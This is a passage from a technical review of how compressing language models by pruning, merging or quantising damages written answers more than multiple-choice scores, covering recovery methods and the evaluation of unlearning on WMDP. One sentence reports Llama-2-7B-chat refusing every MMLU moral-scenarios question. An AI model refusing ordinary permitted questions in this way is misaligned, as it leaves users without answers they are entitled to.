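The merged expert's output is correct on average but off by 1.6 on every token. The formula gives the same error, since 0.4² × 0.16 × 10² = 2.56, which is 1.6 squared. The merged layer no longer distinguishes code from stories.

After pruning, the router can still weight each surviving expert separately. Pruning causes an error only when the router would have chosen the deleted expert, and the size of that error depends on the expert's gate and output, not on how much r varies. Lasby and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is always better, but they expect merging to do worse in models with many small experts, where each gate is small and the proportions vary a lot.

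Their measurements fit this explanation. In a two-dimensional projection of the experts' average outputs, merging shrank the spread by up to a factor of 100 in the late layers of Qwen3-30B, while pruning left the surviving experts where they were. The shrinkage was less apparent in Mixtral and Llama-4-Scout, which have fewer and larger experts.

None of this explains why multiple-choice scores hold up. The formula does not depend on the task, so a merged expert makes the same kind of error when the model reads an exam question. Lasby and colleagues suggest that an "average expert" may be good enough for choosing among supplied options, while writing requires finer control. This is a conjecture, and they report no experiment that isolates it. It also can't explain the damage in models that were only pruned, such as the Qwen3-30B that lost all its programming ability after frequency pruning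 with C4.

### Merging without summed gates

Summing the gates can't be the whole problem either. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) compared REAP pruning with REAM, a newer merging method that doesn't sum the gates. They used an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B and five tasks from a web-hosting company. With a quarter fewer experts, both methods kept nearly all of their original scores on the three tasks with short, closed answers. On the two writing tasks, pruning kept 93.6% of the original score and merging kept 62.5%.

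The model wrote its own answers in all five tasks, so log-likelihood scoring can't have produced this gap. Length doesn't explain it well. One task asks whether a website description mentions colours or fonts, and the original model's typical answer has 23 tokens. Another asks for a sentence or two advertising a domain name, which typically takes 20. After merging, the score on the first fell by half a point and on the second by 31 points. (The researchers used greedy decoding for the first and sampling for the second, which may account for some of the difference.)

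The prompt for the advertising texts is in English and asks for an opening like "This domain is" in the customer's language. The merged model often copied the English word "This" before switching languages, as in "This dominio es". The error appeared in nearly 40% of its non-English answers, compared with 3.3% of the original model's.

In the other writing task, marketing emails in HTML, the merged model also mainly became worse at following strict format rules, as with Qwen's brackets. The share of emails that met every format requirement fell from 88.7% to 54.5%, under rules the researchers had slightly relaxed. The emails that passed were almost as good as before, averaging 75.0 out of 100 compared with 79.2. Only 3% of the merged model's emails ran on to the length limit, so endless repetition caused few of the failures.

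### Knowledge holds up better than other abilities

The widest survey of what compression removes is *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), which tested seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. The figures below are the percentage of the original model's score that remained after compression. Wanda sets half the weights to zero, and Minitron-Depth is a Llama with half its layers removed, then retrained on about 94 billion tokens.

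| Model and method | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 84 | 68 | 40 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Minitron-Depth | 92 | 66 | 47 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit GPTQ | 100 | 90 | 81 | 89 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda | 90 | 93 | 79 | 84 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit GPTQ | 99 | 96 | 99 | 91 |

Von Rad and colleagues call the pattern a knowledge bias. It is strong in Llama and much weaker in Qwen, where pruning lowered multilingual scores slightly less than knowledge scores. The last column rests on 300 prompts, so a loss of ten points there could be due to chance.

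The percentages of scores retained aren't corrected for guessing, which matters most for the reasoning column. One of its three tests, GPQA-Diamond, has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The original Llama scored 33.3% and the Wanda version 23.3%. The Wanda version therefore counts as retaining 70% of the original score, though it did no better than guessing. If we correct all the multiple-choice tests for chance, the Wanda version kept about 74% of the original's knowledge score and 17% of its reasoning score, and the gap between the two widens from 44 points to 57.

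The multilingual results are the clearest evidence for lost abilities. Minitron-Depth kept 99% of its above-chance score on MMLU in English, but only 57% on a smaller, multilingual version. Both tests are multiple choice and were scored the same way, so the loss must come from the content. The retraining text may have caused it as much as the missing layers did. The Wanda version of Llama does not show this contrast, as it kept 43% in English and 51% across languages.

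Von Rad and colleagues also found that calibration data affects which abilities survive. When they pruned Llama with SparseGPT, another method that removes half the weights, using mathematics and science questions instead of the usual web text raised the GSM8K score from 36.9% to 55.0%. MMLU rose as well. The 2026 paper *What We Keep of What We Forget* reports results for OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, after half its experts were pruned with GSM8K as the calibration data. The pruned model scored 44.3% on GSM8K, against 45.5% for the original, but its multiple-choice average fell from 66.8% to 54.0%.

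Lost abilities would be consistent with this reversal, and with the pruned Kimi-K2 that could repair software but not pass exams. Neither of the first two explanations predicts this pattern. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that the gap more often favors multiple choice because developers usually check compression methods on tests like MMLU and ARC, so the methods in common use are the ones that preserve those scores.

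### Content and format change together

Most of these comparisons change both the skill being tested and the answer format. UniComp, for example, scores knowledge tests by log-likelihood and reasoning tests by written answers. If a model does worse on GSM8K than on MMLU, the cause could be the arithmetic, the need to write out a solution, or both. These causes can be separated only by testing the same questions in both formats.

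One set of UniComp results suggests that format failures can look like lost reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues removed less than 10% of Llama's weights, pruning only selected parts such as the first half of its layers. Knowledge scores stayed above 92%, but reasoning retention fell to between 10% and 21%, compared with 40% when Wanda removed half of the weights. If the 10% figure averages the same three reasoning tests, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond can't have been above 10%, although guessing gives 25%. A model can score that far below chance only if it avoids the right answers or, more plausibly, often fails to give an answer that the scoring program recognises.

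Lost skills also can't explain every recorded collapse. Mistral without eight MLP layers did almost as badly on NQ-Open as on GSM8K, although short factual answers need no calculation or brackets. Its MMLU score held up, so it could evidently still use much of its factual knowledge when given the options.

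## Fourth explanation: the answer survives but no longer comes first

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a pruned model the same questions in multiple-choice and free-form formats, so the content of the questions can't explain a difference in score. They conclude that pruning often lowers the right answer's rank without removing the answer from the model. A different answer then ranks first, and greedy decoding selects it.

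Hoang, Cho and colleagues had already raised this idea in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023), where they asked whether compressed models had forgotten their knowledge or merely displaced it. They favoured displacement because trained prompts helped at least as much as extra trained weights. However, neither helped much, raising the average score of a 3-bit Llama-7B from 57.6% to 58.8% at best. They also describe all nine tests as multiple choice, so the experiment could not show whether the model had trouble writing answers it still knew.

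### The same question before and after pruning

Wen and colleagues ran their main experiment on Qwen3-8B. They set half the model's weights to zero without retraining it. They selected those weights with Wanda, a method based on the size of each weight and the strength of the activations it multiplies. The questions came from TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering dataset, with 200 in each of nine languages.

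Every prompt contained a passage with the answer, then the question and a request to answer in a few words. The model wrote up to 32 tokens with greedy decoding. A program marked the output correct if it contained the reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. In the multiple-choice version, the program compared the log-likelihood of the reference answer with those of three distractors, which were answers to other questions in the same language.

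The researchers kept only the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats. They then measured the dissociation rate, the share of these questions for which the pruned model could still select the correct answer but could no longer write it. The rate was 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because Wen and colleagues found few questions lost in both formats. A model that had lost an answer completely would still pick it from four options a quarter of the time, so luck would produce one correct choice for every three questions lost in both formats.

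One question was when the Azores were discovered. The original model wrote "Around 1427", and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which the program marked wrong. The pruned model still selected "Around 1427" from the four options.

The example also shows a weakness in the scoring. The year 1427 is in the 15th century, so the pruned model's answer is vaguer than the original's but not false. An answer of "In 1427" would also fail, because it lacks the word "around". Some of the lost answers may therefore be changes of wording. Wen and colleagues say that token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, shows the same trend, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

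### How far the right answer falls

If pruning had erased an answer, its first token should rank far down the model's list of possible next tokens. After pruning, the median rank was 3.5 among the questions that became selectable only, compared with 17 among questions that the original model had already failed. The low median for the selectable-only questions fits the margin argument.

Wen and colleagues also compare these ranks with the 151,936-token vocabulary. The comparison proves little, because the passage and the question rule out most of the vocabulary before the model has settled on any particular answer. A rank of 17 is also within about the top 0.01%, yet the original model got those questions wrong.

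The first token can also be a poor proxy for the answer. In the Azores example it was "Around", which ranked third after pruning. That shows the model was close to starting with an approximate date, but not that it was close to writing 1427. In scripts that the tokenizer cuts into small pieces, the first token may be an even poorer proxy. Beam search and repeated sampling give better evidence that the model can still produce the whole answer. They recovered some of the missed answers, though far fewer in Bengali and Telugu than in Swahili.

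### Three steps from writing to scoring

The researchers also tested a format halfway between the other two. The prompt listed the right answer and three distractors, but the model still had to write its reply. The damage from pruning shrank at each step:

| Format | How the model answers | Mean normalised drop |
|---|---|---|
| Open generation | Writes an answer without seeing candidates | 0.21 |
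| Candidates shown | Writes an answer after seeing four candidates | 0.10 |
| Log-likelihood scoring | Writes nothing; the most probable candidate counts | 0.05 |

The normalisation is needed because the formats start from very different scores. Wen and colleagues describe it in words as the drop relative to the accuracy that could be lost in that format, which most naturally means the share of the above-chance score that pruning removed. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, which gives 3.2/65, or 0.05, as in the table. Guessing scores almost zero in open generation, where accuracy on half of the questions fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. This gives 0.19, close to the reported mean of 0.21.

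Showing the candidates appears to provide most of the protection (0.11 of the total difference of 0.16), and sparing the model the writing provides the rest (0.05). This split is less certain than the order of the three formats, because it depends on the guessing score assumed for the middle format, which the paper doesn't specify. A model that copied one of the four candidates at random would be right 25% of the time. If Wen and colleagues assumed a guessing score of zero, correcting for guessing would raise the middle figure from 0.10 to about 0.15, and avoiding the writing would then matter more than seeing the candidates.

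### What the controls rule out

A list of candidates might help the model just by showing it what kind of answer to give. To check this, Wen and colleagues varied the list and had the model write its answer each time.

| Candidates in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Three distractors without the right answer | 42.2% |
| Four unrelated candidates | 32.1% |
| The right answer and three distractors | 75.8% |

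Lists without the right answer made things worse, so the list format itself doesn't help. But only lists with the right answer give the model the exact wording that the scoring program looks for, so part of the rise to 75.8% could come from the wording.

It is also unclear which model these figures describe. The 46.9% without candidates equals the original model's accuracy in the decoding experiment, where the pruned model scored 37.8%. If the control was run on the original model, it shows that candidates help in general but not whether they help a pruned model more.

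The researchers also checked whether the distractors were too easy by replacing them with the three other answers that shared the most three-character sequences with the right one. With the new distractors, pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 85.0% to 82.1%, nearly the same loss as with the original ones, and the dissociation rate averaged 26.5% instead of 27.2%.

This control doesn't fix the most serious problem. The harder distractors were still answers to other questions, so they would often be missing from the passage, which contained the right answer. A model could score well by giving a higher probability to words it had just read, without knowing the answer or even understanding the question. Distractors taken from the same passage would be a stricter test.

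The passage also limits what the experiment can show about knowledge, because the model could find the date of the Azores' discovery in the text and didn't have to remember it. Results from von Rad and colleagues suggest that recognition is less robust when a model must rely on memory. Their multilingual version of MMLU supplies no passage, and Wanda lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score on it from 60.5% to 54.6%. That is a loss of 0.17 of its above-chance score, and Llama-3.1-8B lost about half. Both losses are far larger than the 0.05 that Wen and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B.

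Their last control changed the calibration text. They had used Wanda with English passages to choose the weights, which might have harmed performance in the other languages. Calibrating on text from all nine languages improved both scores, but the gap between them stayed at about 44 percentage points. In Lasby and colleagues' results, by contrast, the choice of calibration text could determine whether exam knowledge or programming ability survived.

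### Other models and longer answers

The pattern also appeared in two other model families and a second dataset. On TyDiQA, the average dissociation rate was 28.1% for Qwen3-8B, 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini. On XQuAD, another multilingual set of questions about passages, it was 31.9% for Qwen3-8B. The differences between models are hard to interpret because the questions were in a chat format for Mistral and Phi but not for Qwen.

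Among the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8- and 14-billion models clearly lost more in open generation than in multiple choice. In the smaller ones, multiple-choice scores fell at least as much, which looks more like the answer itself was lost. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that large models store the relevant information more redundantly. Phi-3-mini had a strong gap despite being smaller than the 8-billion Qwen model, so size alone doesn't determine whether the gap appears.

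The damage was mostly in languages other than English. Accuracy in open generation dropped by 21.3 points in Swahili but only 1.1 in English, whereas most of the collapses described in the other sections occurred on English tests. The answers were also only a few words long. A drop in the right token's rank to third can explain why a pruned model gives the wrong date, but a collapse into digits and timestamps would also require the wrong first token to cause further errors.

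Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) offer a competing explanation in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*. They removed whole attention heads and MLP channels from Llama chat models, and argue that much of the drop in performance is a failure to respond coherently or in the expected form. Removing 30% of the structures from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 0.74 to 0.41, while its knowledge and reasoning scores declined more slowly.

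They also ran a program that flags highly repetitive text on the answers to GSM8K problems. It flagged 0.3% of the original model's answers and 27% after half the structures were removed. In one flagged answer, the model was supposed to work out a person's age but wrote long chains of "+ 3". The solution never got as far as a final answer, so there was no obvious sense in which the right answer ranked just below the one the model chose.

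But the flagged answers made up only about 30% of the failures at that level, so most wrong answers were still coherent by this measure. Salim and colleagues' results with lighter pruning fit their interpretation even less well. With text from books as calibration data, removing 10% of the structures cut the GSM8K score from 72.3% to 18.7%, while the average on MMLU and ARC fell only from 54.5% to 50.5%, and IFEval from 76.4% to 70.2%. The model still followed most instructions but had lost three quarters of its arithmetic score, which suggests lost skills or accumulated errors more than a general failure to respond.

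### Scored and written answers differ in unaltered models too

The two formats can disagree even in an unpruned model. In *Beyond Probabilities*, Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) compared the option with the highest probability to the option the model named in its written reply. LLaMA-2-70B-chat scored 56.6% on MMLU by letter probabilities and 55.5% by written replies, but the two methods agreed on only 84.5% of the questions. For the base model Mistral-7B, they agreed on 43.5%.

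In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on chat models. They told each model to reply with a single letter and used a trained classifier to identify which option the model chose in its written reply.

| Model | Questions where the choices differ | MMLU, written | MMLU, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
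| Llama-2-13B-chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Here the written answers were better than the choices based on letter probabilities, the reverse of the usual pattern in pruned models. Refusals caused some of the disagreement between the two. Llama-2-7B-chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, although its letter probabilities still yielded a choice. On survey questions about public issues, its written answer differed from its most probable letter 66.2% of the time under the loosest instructions.

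Newer models still have the problem. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited cybersecurity tests and found that the two methods gave different scores for eight of ten models. The median difference was 2.8 percentage points and the maximum was 40.9.

Some of these differences come from errors in the evaluation set-up. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports four MMLU scores for the same weights. Three compatible configurations gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth checked for the answer letter at the first position after a chat template, where the model does not give its answer, and produced a score of 21.1%. An evaluator who used this configuration only for the altered model would have mistaken the set-up error for a collapse in performance.

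In most of these comparisons, the options stayed in the prompt. Removing them usually makes the task harder. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 questions, with and without options, and scores were roughly 11% to 22% lower without them. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of models that listen to long recordings, 19% of the paired results were right only in multiple choice and 6% only in writing. These figures exclude the 39% of pairs whose written answers earned partial credit. Options can also mislead models. On one question, all five models wrote the right answer, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

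An unaltered model can also have an answer available without producing it. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that right answers were often among the most probable tokens when the model wrote something else. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recall facts that they had reproduced when given the original Wikipedia context. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than questions in the original order for any of the 13 models. However, the models wrote their choices, so this test did not use log-likelihood scoring.

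Some answers are much harder for a model to produce than a rank of 3.5 suggests. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the hidden states of three unaltered models. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

This is why Wen and colleagues kept only questions that the original model got right in both formats. On half of the questions, the original Qwen3-8B scored 90.0% in multiple choice but only 46.9% in open generation. Even before pruning, it could evidently select but not write the answer to about four in ten of them. Without this filter, an evaluator would count those failures as damage from pruning. The problem may be worst in the languages where pruning did the most harm, because Lyu and colleagues found that the two methods agreed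 less often in five other languages than in English.

However, the selection includes only questions the model answered correctly before pruning, so it counts right answers that become wrong but misses wrong answers that become right. Even a harmless alteration would flip some answers with narrow margins, as random noise did in the experiments of Dutta and colleagues. The English results probably contain many such flips, because 12% of the selected answers became selectable only, while accuracy over all English questions fell by just 1.1 points. The much higher rates in Swahili and Bengali are stronger evidence of damage. Wen and colleagues could measure how often harmless changes flip answers by repeating the test with a little random noise instead of pruning.

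## Whether lost generation can be restored

If pruning only moves the right answer down the model's list of candidates, repairs that take little compute, such as allowing extra attempts, should bring it back. If pruning removes a skill, such as calculating, those repairs should achieve little, and the skill should be hard to restore even with retraining. Researchers have tried both low-compute repairs and retraining, though mostly on different models.

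### More attempts, or one example

Wen and colleagues tried two simple decoding methods on the pruned Qwen3-8B, which could often select answers it no longer wrote. On 100 questions in each of nine languages, pruning had lowered greedy accuracy by about nine points. When the model sampled ten answers per question, pruning lowered the chance that at least one was right only slightly, from 57.0% to 56.3%. With beam search over five paths, the chance that at least one path contained the right answer fell by 2.9 points.

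Of the 560 questions that the pruned model missed under greedy decoding, beam search recovered 20.2% and sampling recovered 30.2%. But sampling also helps the undamaged original model. Over five random seeds, it recovered 31.4% of the pruned model's failures and 19.5% of the original model's.

The share of failures that sampling recovered ranged from 59% in Swahili to 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Bengali also had the highest share of answers that the pruned model could select but not write, so an answer that is easy to select can still be hard to generate by sampling.

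Including one solved example in the prompt also helped. The table shows how many percentage points lower the pruned model's accuracy was than the original's.

| Language | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Russian | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Bengali | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Telugu | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The example came from a different question, so it couldn't supply the missing answer. But it did show the model what a good answer looks like, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the improvement may be in style.

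### What one success in ten means

Success in any of ten samples is an upper bound on useful accuracy, because someone has to know which of the ten is right. A user normally gets one answer. The measure is also insensitive. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If pruning lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 90% to 30%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls only from almost 100% to 97%. Some successes may also be luck, since a passage may contain only a few dates and ten attempts can cover most of them.

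The answers in this test were short, so their easy recovery is only weak evidence that long ones can be recovered. Suppose a long solution has five points where the probability of the right token has fallen to 30%, and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. One attempt succeeds 0.24% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds 2.4% of the time. With ten such points, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 0.006%.

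### Sampling whole solutions

In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed four of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's 36 layers and then sampled longer answers from it. The last column gives the original model's score with a single greedy answer.

| Test | Pruned, 1 attempt | Pruned, best of 64 | Original, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.0% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| MATH-500 | 17.7% | 58.6% | 89.4% |
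| HumanEval | 2.7% | 20.1% | 75.0% |
| MT-Bench | 2.19 | 5.88 | 6.95 |

The researchers conclude that pruning makes whole solutions less likely but doesn't erase them. The GSM8K results support this best, but on HumanEval the pruned model solved only a fifth of the tasks even with 64 attempts at each. The comparison also favours the pruned model, because the original got only one attempt. Many GSM8K answers are small whole numbers, which a model can sometimes guess by chance in 64 attempts.

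Song and Zheng (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*. They gave original and pruned models the same number of attempts, 2,048 per mathematics problem and 512 per programming task, and counted the problems solved at least once. The table shows the pruned models' counts as a share of the original's, averaged over four tests.

| What they halved | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
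|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| Width of the MLP layers | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Number of layers | 9.4% | 5.4% |

Demotion describes the expert-pruned models well, but not the models with half their layers removed. The expert-pruned models could still solve as many problems as before, though GLM-4.7-Flash kept only 75.8% of its accuracy on a single attempt. However, the three operations aren't equally severe. Expert pruning leaves the computation per token almost unchanged, because the router still picks the same number of experts for each token.

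An altered model can also retain the ability to produce an answer but need too many attempts to be practical. After Song and Zheng removed 80% of the Qwen model's experts, it needed 1,319 attempts to solve 90% as many problems as the original on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 20 attempts for the original. The pruned model generated about 60 times as many tokens in the process. Song and Zheng also caution that a solution they never saw may be rare rather than impossible.

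Repeated sampling can fail to restore accuracy on hard problems even when only a few layers are removed. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* that after two or more layers were removed from Qwen3-8B, 32 attempts weren't enough to match the original model on AIME. Changing the decoding settings didn't help either. With one layer removed, a strong penalty on repeated tokens cut accuracy from 47.8% to 12.2%.

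*Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also finds that removing whole structures from a model harms its reasoning at every length tested. But models with individual weights pruned, as in Wen and colleagues' test, could outperform the originals, so the kind of pruning evidently matters as much as the kind of repair.

### Retraining on the original model's answers

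Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from several chat models, then fine-tuned them on the original models' answers to general instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct regained about 90% of its original score on seven multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on four that required written answers. The 90% isn't corrected for guessing. The reported scores imply that the model regained about 84% of its above-chance accuracy, which makes the gap smaller but still large.

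Recovery depended heavily on the source of the training answers. When trained on the answers supplied in the same instruction dataset, Llama regained only 32.2% of its written score.

Training on more data improved some skills but worsened others. After training on a million self-generated answers, with about ten times the usual compute and data, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 54% of its original GSM8K score, compared with 33% after the usual training. Its summaries and one of its two programming scores got worse, and the average over the written tests rose only from 47% to 48% of the original. The usual training had also repaired the damaged skills unevenly, recovering nearly two thirds of the accuracy lost on one-digit arithmetic, for a score of 74%, but only about a fifth of the accuracy lost on missing brackets, for a score of 49.5%.

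Shrestha and colleagues then made the task easier. They trained all the weights on the original models' solutions to GSM8K's training problems and tested on GSM8K. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to a peak of 51.5%, against 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4%. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, against 46.1%. Incorrect training solutions may explain part of Mistral's result, since only 42.6% of its solutions were correct, compared with 86.0% for Llama and 94.3% for Qwen.

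The pruned models can do better than these peaks. Llama, also with eight layers removed, scored 60.1% on GSM8K after the training on general instructions, but only 51.5% after the training on GSM8K itself. The lower score must therefore be partly due to the training recipe.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct GSM8K answers improved scores a little further. Applied to models already fine-tuned on general instructions, it raised Qwen from 33% to 42% of its original score and Mistral from 40% to about 61%. Mistral's score fell sharply when training continued beyond 1,500 steps.

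Much longer training hasn't clearly solved the problem. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned Minitron-Depth, the heavily retrained Llama with half its layers, on self-generated answers. It kept 49.2% of the original's GSM8K score and 34.3% of its programming score. But Minitron-Depth's developers removed twice the share of layers and used different data, and they reported better results after further training stages that the public version lacks. Shrestha and colleagues treat the case as suggestive and don't claim that recovery is impossible.

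Fine-tuning can also repair an answer's form but not its content. When Wang and colleagues trained pruned models on up to 10,000 worked solutions, the models almost stopped repeating themselves word for word, but those missing two or three layers stayed well below the original model's accuracy on long problems. Before training, one pruned model kept repeating that 17 divides a certain number. After training, it wrote a tidy solution based on the wrong prime, 11, and answered 5 instead of 110.

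### Stronger repairs in 2026

Zhang and colleagues had more success with on-policy distillation. The pruned model writes an answer, the original model gives its next-token probabilities at every position in that answer, and training moves the pruned model's probabilities closer to the original's. The pruned model therefore learns to continue after its own mistakes, which it doesn't learn from teacher forcing on fixed texts.

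They removed nine of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's 36 layers and compared several kinds of training. The written average below covers eight tests, four of them graded by an LLM judge. Because the judge's lowest mark is 1 out of 10, the lowest possible average is 5. Guessing would average about 31 on the multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7 | 75.2 |
| Pruned, no retraining | 45.7 | 5.7 |
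| Fine-tuned on answers from a dataset | 74.9 | 21.2 |
| Distilled on those same fixed answers | 74.4 | 30.5 |
| Distilled on its own answers, one pass | 67.6 | 48.5 |
| Distilled on its own answers, three passes | 71.6 | 55.4 |

Pruning badly damaged both scores. Ordinary fine-tuning then restored the multiple-choice score to 96% of the original model's, measured above chance, but the written score to only 23%, measured above the floor. Multiple-choice testing alone would have made the repair look nearly complete.

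On-policy distillation restored much more of the model's writing ability. After three passes, its MT-Bench score was 4.89, up from 1.09 after pruning. The original model scored 6.95. Both kinds of distillation used the original model's probabilities, so the large advantage of training on the pruned model's own text suggests that accumulated errors caused part of the collapse. However, the two methods also used different loss functions, which may account for some of that advantage.

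Other results from the same model look more like lost skills. When Zhang and colleagues left mathematics out of the training prompts, the model scored 8.0% on GSM8K instead of 62.7%. When they left out programming, it scored 0.6% on HumanEval instead of 43.9%, even though it had regained some general fluency in both cases. Reinforcement learning based on whether final answers were correct also failed, leaving GSM8K below 1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the damaged model rarely producing a correct answer to reward. Sampling had easily found correct GSM8K answers with four layers removed, so the larger cut seems to have made them too rare to find this way.

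Choosing more carefully which parameters to remove makes the repair easier. In *ReCal*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's parameters by narrowing its MLP layers. Average accuracy on three years of AIME fell from 61% to 2.2%, and fine-tuning followed by on-policy distillation raised it to 41.7%. They then ran a trial pruning to find the tokens whose predictions suffered most, and gave those tokens more weight when choosing what to remove. The new version scored 25.7% before retraining and 48.5% after.

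The damage in the first version was concentrated in a fifth of the tokens, which accounted for more than 80% of the KL divergence from the original model. After retraining, the same tokens still accounted for 69% of the remaining divergence.

The fullest restoration came from pruning in small steps with training after each. *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduced Qwen-2.5-7B to about 5 billion parameters this way, and its GSM8K score fell only from 85.7% to 84.9%. The model scored zero when it was pruned in one step and then trained with the same reinforcement learning. Gemma-2-9B, also cut to about 5 billion parameters, went from 70.0% to 70.6% with gradual pruning, but fell to 58.7% when pruned in one step.

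These scores don't prove that the old ability survived, because Gemma could have relearned it by training on a pool of 1.25 million mathematics problems with worked solutions. The original models didn't get this extra training and might also have improved with it. Qwen's recovery is better evidence, because its rewards depended only on whether its answers were right, and it wasn't shown how to solve the problems.

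### An experiment that could decide

The evidence for demotion and the evidence for lost skills can both be right, because the studies altered their models differently and set different tasks. Wen and colleagues pruned individual weights and asked for a few words that the model could find in a passage, while Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and asked for calculations and programs. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing both repairs, sampling and retraining, on one model, but they sampled from a version with four layers removed and retrained a version with nine removed.

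A decisive experiment would apply both repairs to the same changed models and the same questions:

1. Remove four, six and nine layers from one model, and keep only questions that the original answers reliably in both written and multiple-choice form.
2. Give the original and each pruned version the same number of attempts and the same example prompts, and record which questions each version can still answer.
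3. Retrain copies of each pruned version, some on prompts from the tested subject and some on prompts from other subjects, and record when each answer returns.
4. Give the same training to an undamaged model of similar size that could never answer these questions, to measure how long learning them for the first time takes.

If pruning only made the correct answers less likely, those that sampling could still find should return early in training, and training on prompts from other subjects should restore many of them. If pruning removed the skill, the answers should return only with training in that subject, and about as slowly as in the model that never had the skill. The result may well differ between removing four layers and removing nine, or between arithmetic and programming.

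## How the gap misleads tests of unlearning

Unlearning is harder to judge than compression. Compression is supposed to leave every score unchanged, so any large fall is a warning, but in unlearning the developer wants one score to fall. Developers often use log-likelihood multiple choice to measure both the knowledge they want to remove and the abilities they want to keep. Neither test requires the model to generate text, so a model that has lost the ability to write can be mistaken for a successful edit.

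Readers of unlearning tests can mistake incoherence for forgetting, because a model that writes nonsense won't reveal the targeted knowledge even if it still has it. They can also take a steady MMLU score as a sign that the model still works well when it can no longer hold a conversation.

### WMDP and MT-Bench results for Zephyr-7B

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test of removed knowledge. It has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, which stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. As in MMLU, the letter the model rates most probable counts as its answer. Ideal unlearning would lower the WMDP score to chance, 25%, and leave the MMLU score unchanged. Li and colleagues also ran MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 judged the model's free-form answers, and only that test showed the worst damage.

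They applied four methods to Zephyr-7B, a chat model. LLMU trains the model to give unwanted text a lower probability, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other text. SCRUB alternates between pushing the model's predictions away from the original model's on unwanted text and pulling them back toward the original's on other text. SSD finds the weights that matter more for unwanted text than for other text and shrinks them.

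The fourth method, RMU, is their own, and it works on hidden states. Let h(t) be the changed model's hidden state for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) the original's. RMU minimises

$$L=E_{\text{forget}}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,E_{\text{retain}}\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

u is a fixed random direction, c sets the size of the target, and α sets the weight of the second term. Training scrambles the model's internal state on text about dangerous subjects and holds it steady on ordinary text, in this case from Wikipedia.

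In the first release of their paper, Li and colleagues used a method called CUT, of which RMU is a simpler version. The figures below come from version 8, dated November 2026.

| | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 7.33 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| RMU | 57.1 | 7.10 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 39.5 |
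| SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 | 50.2 | 35.0 |

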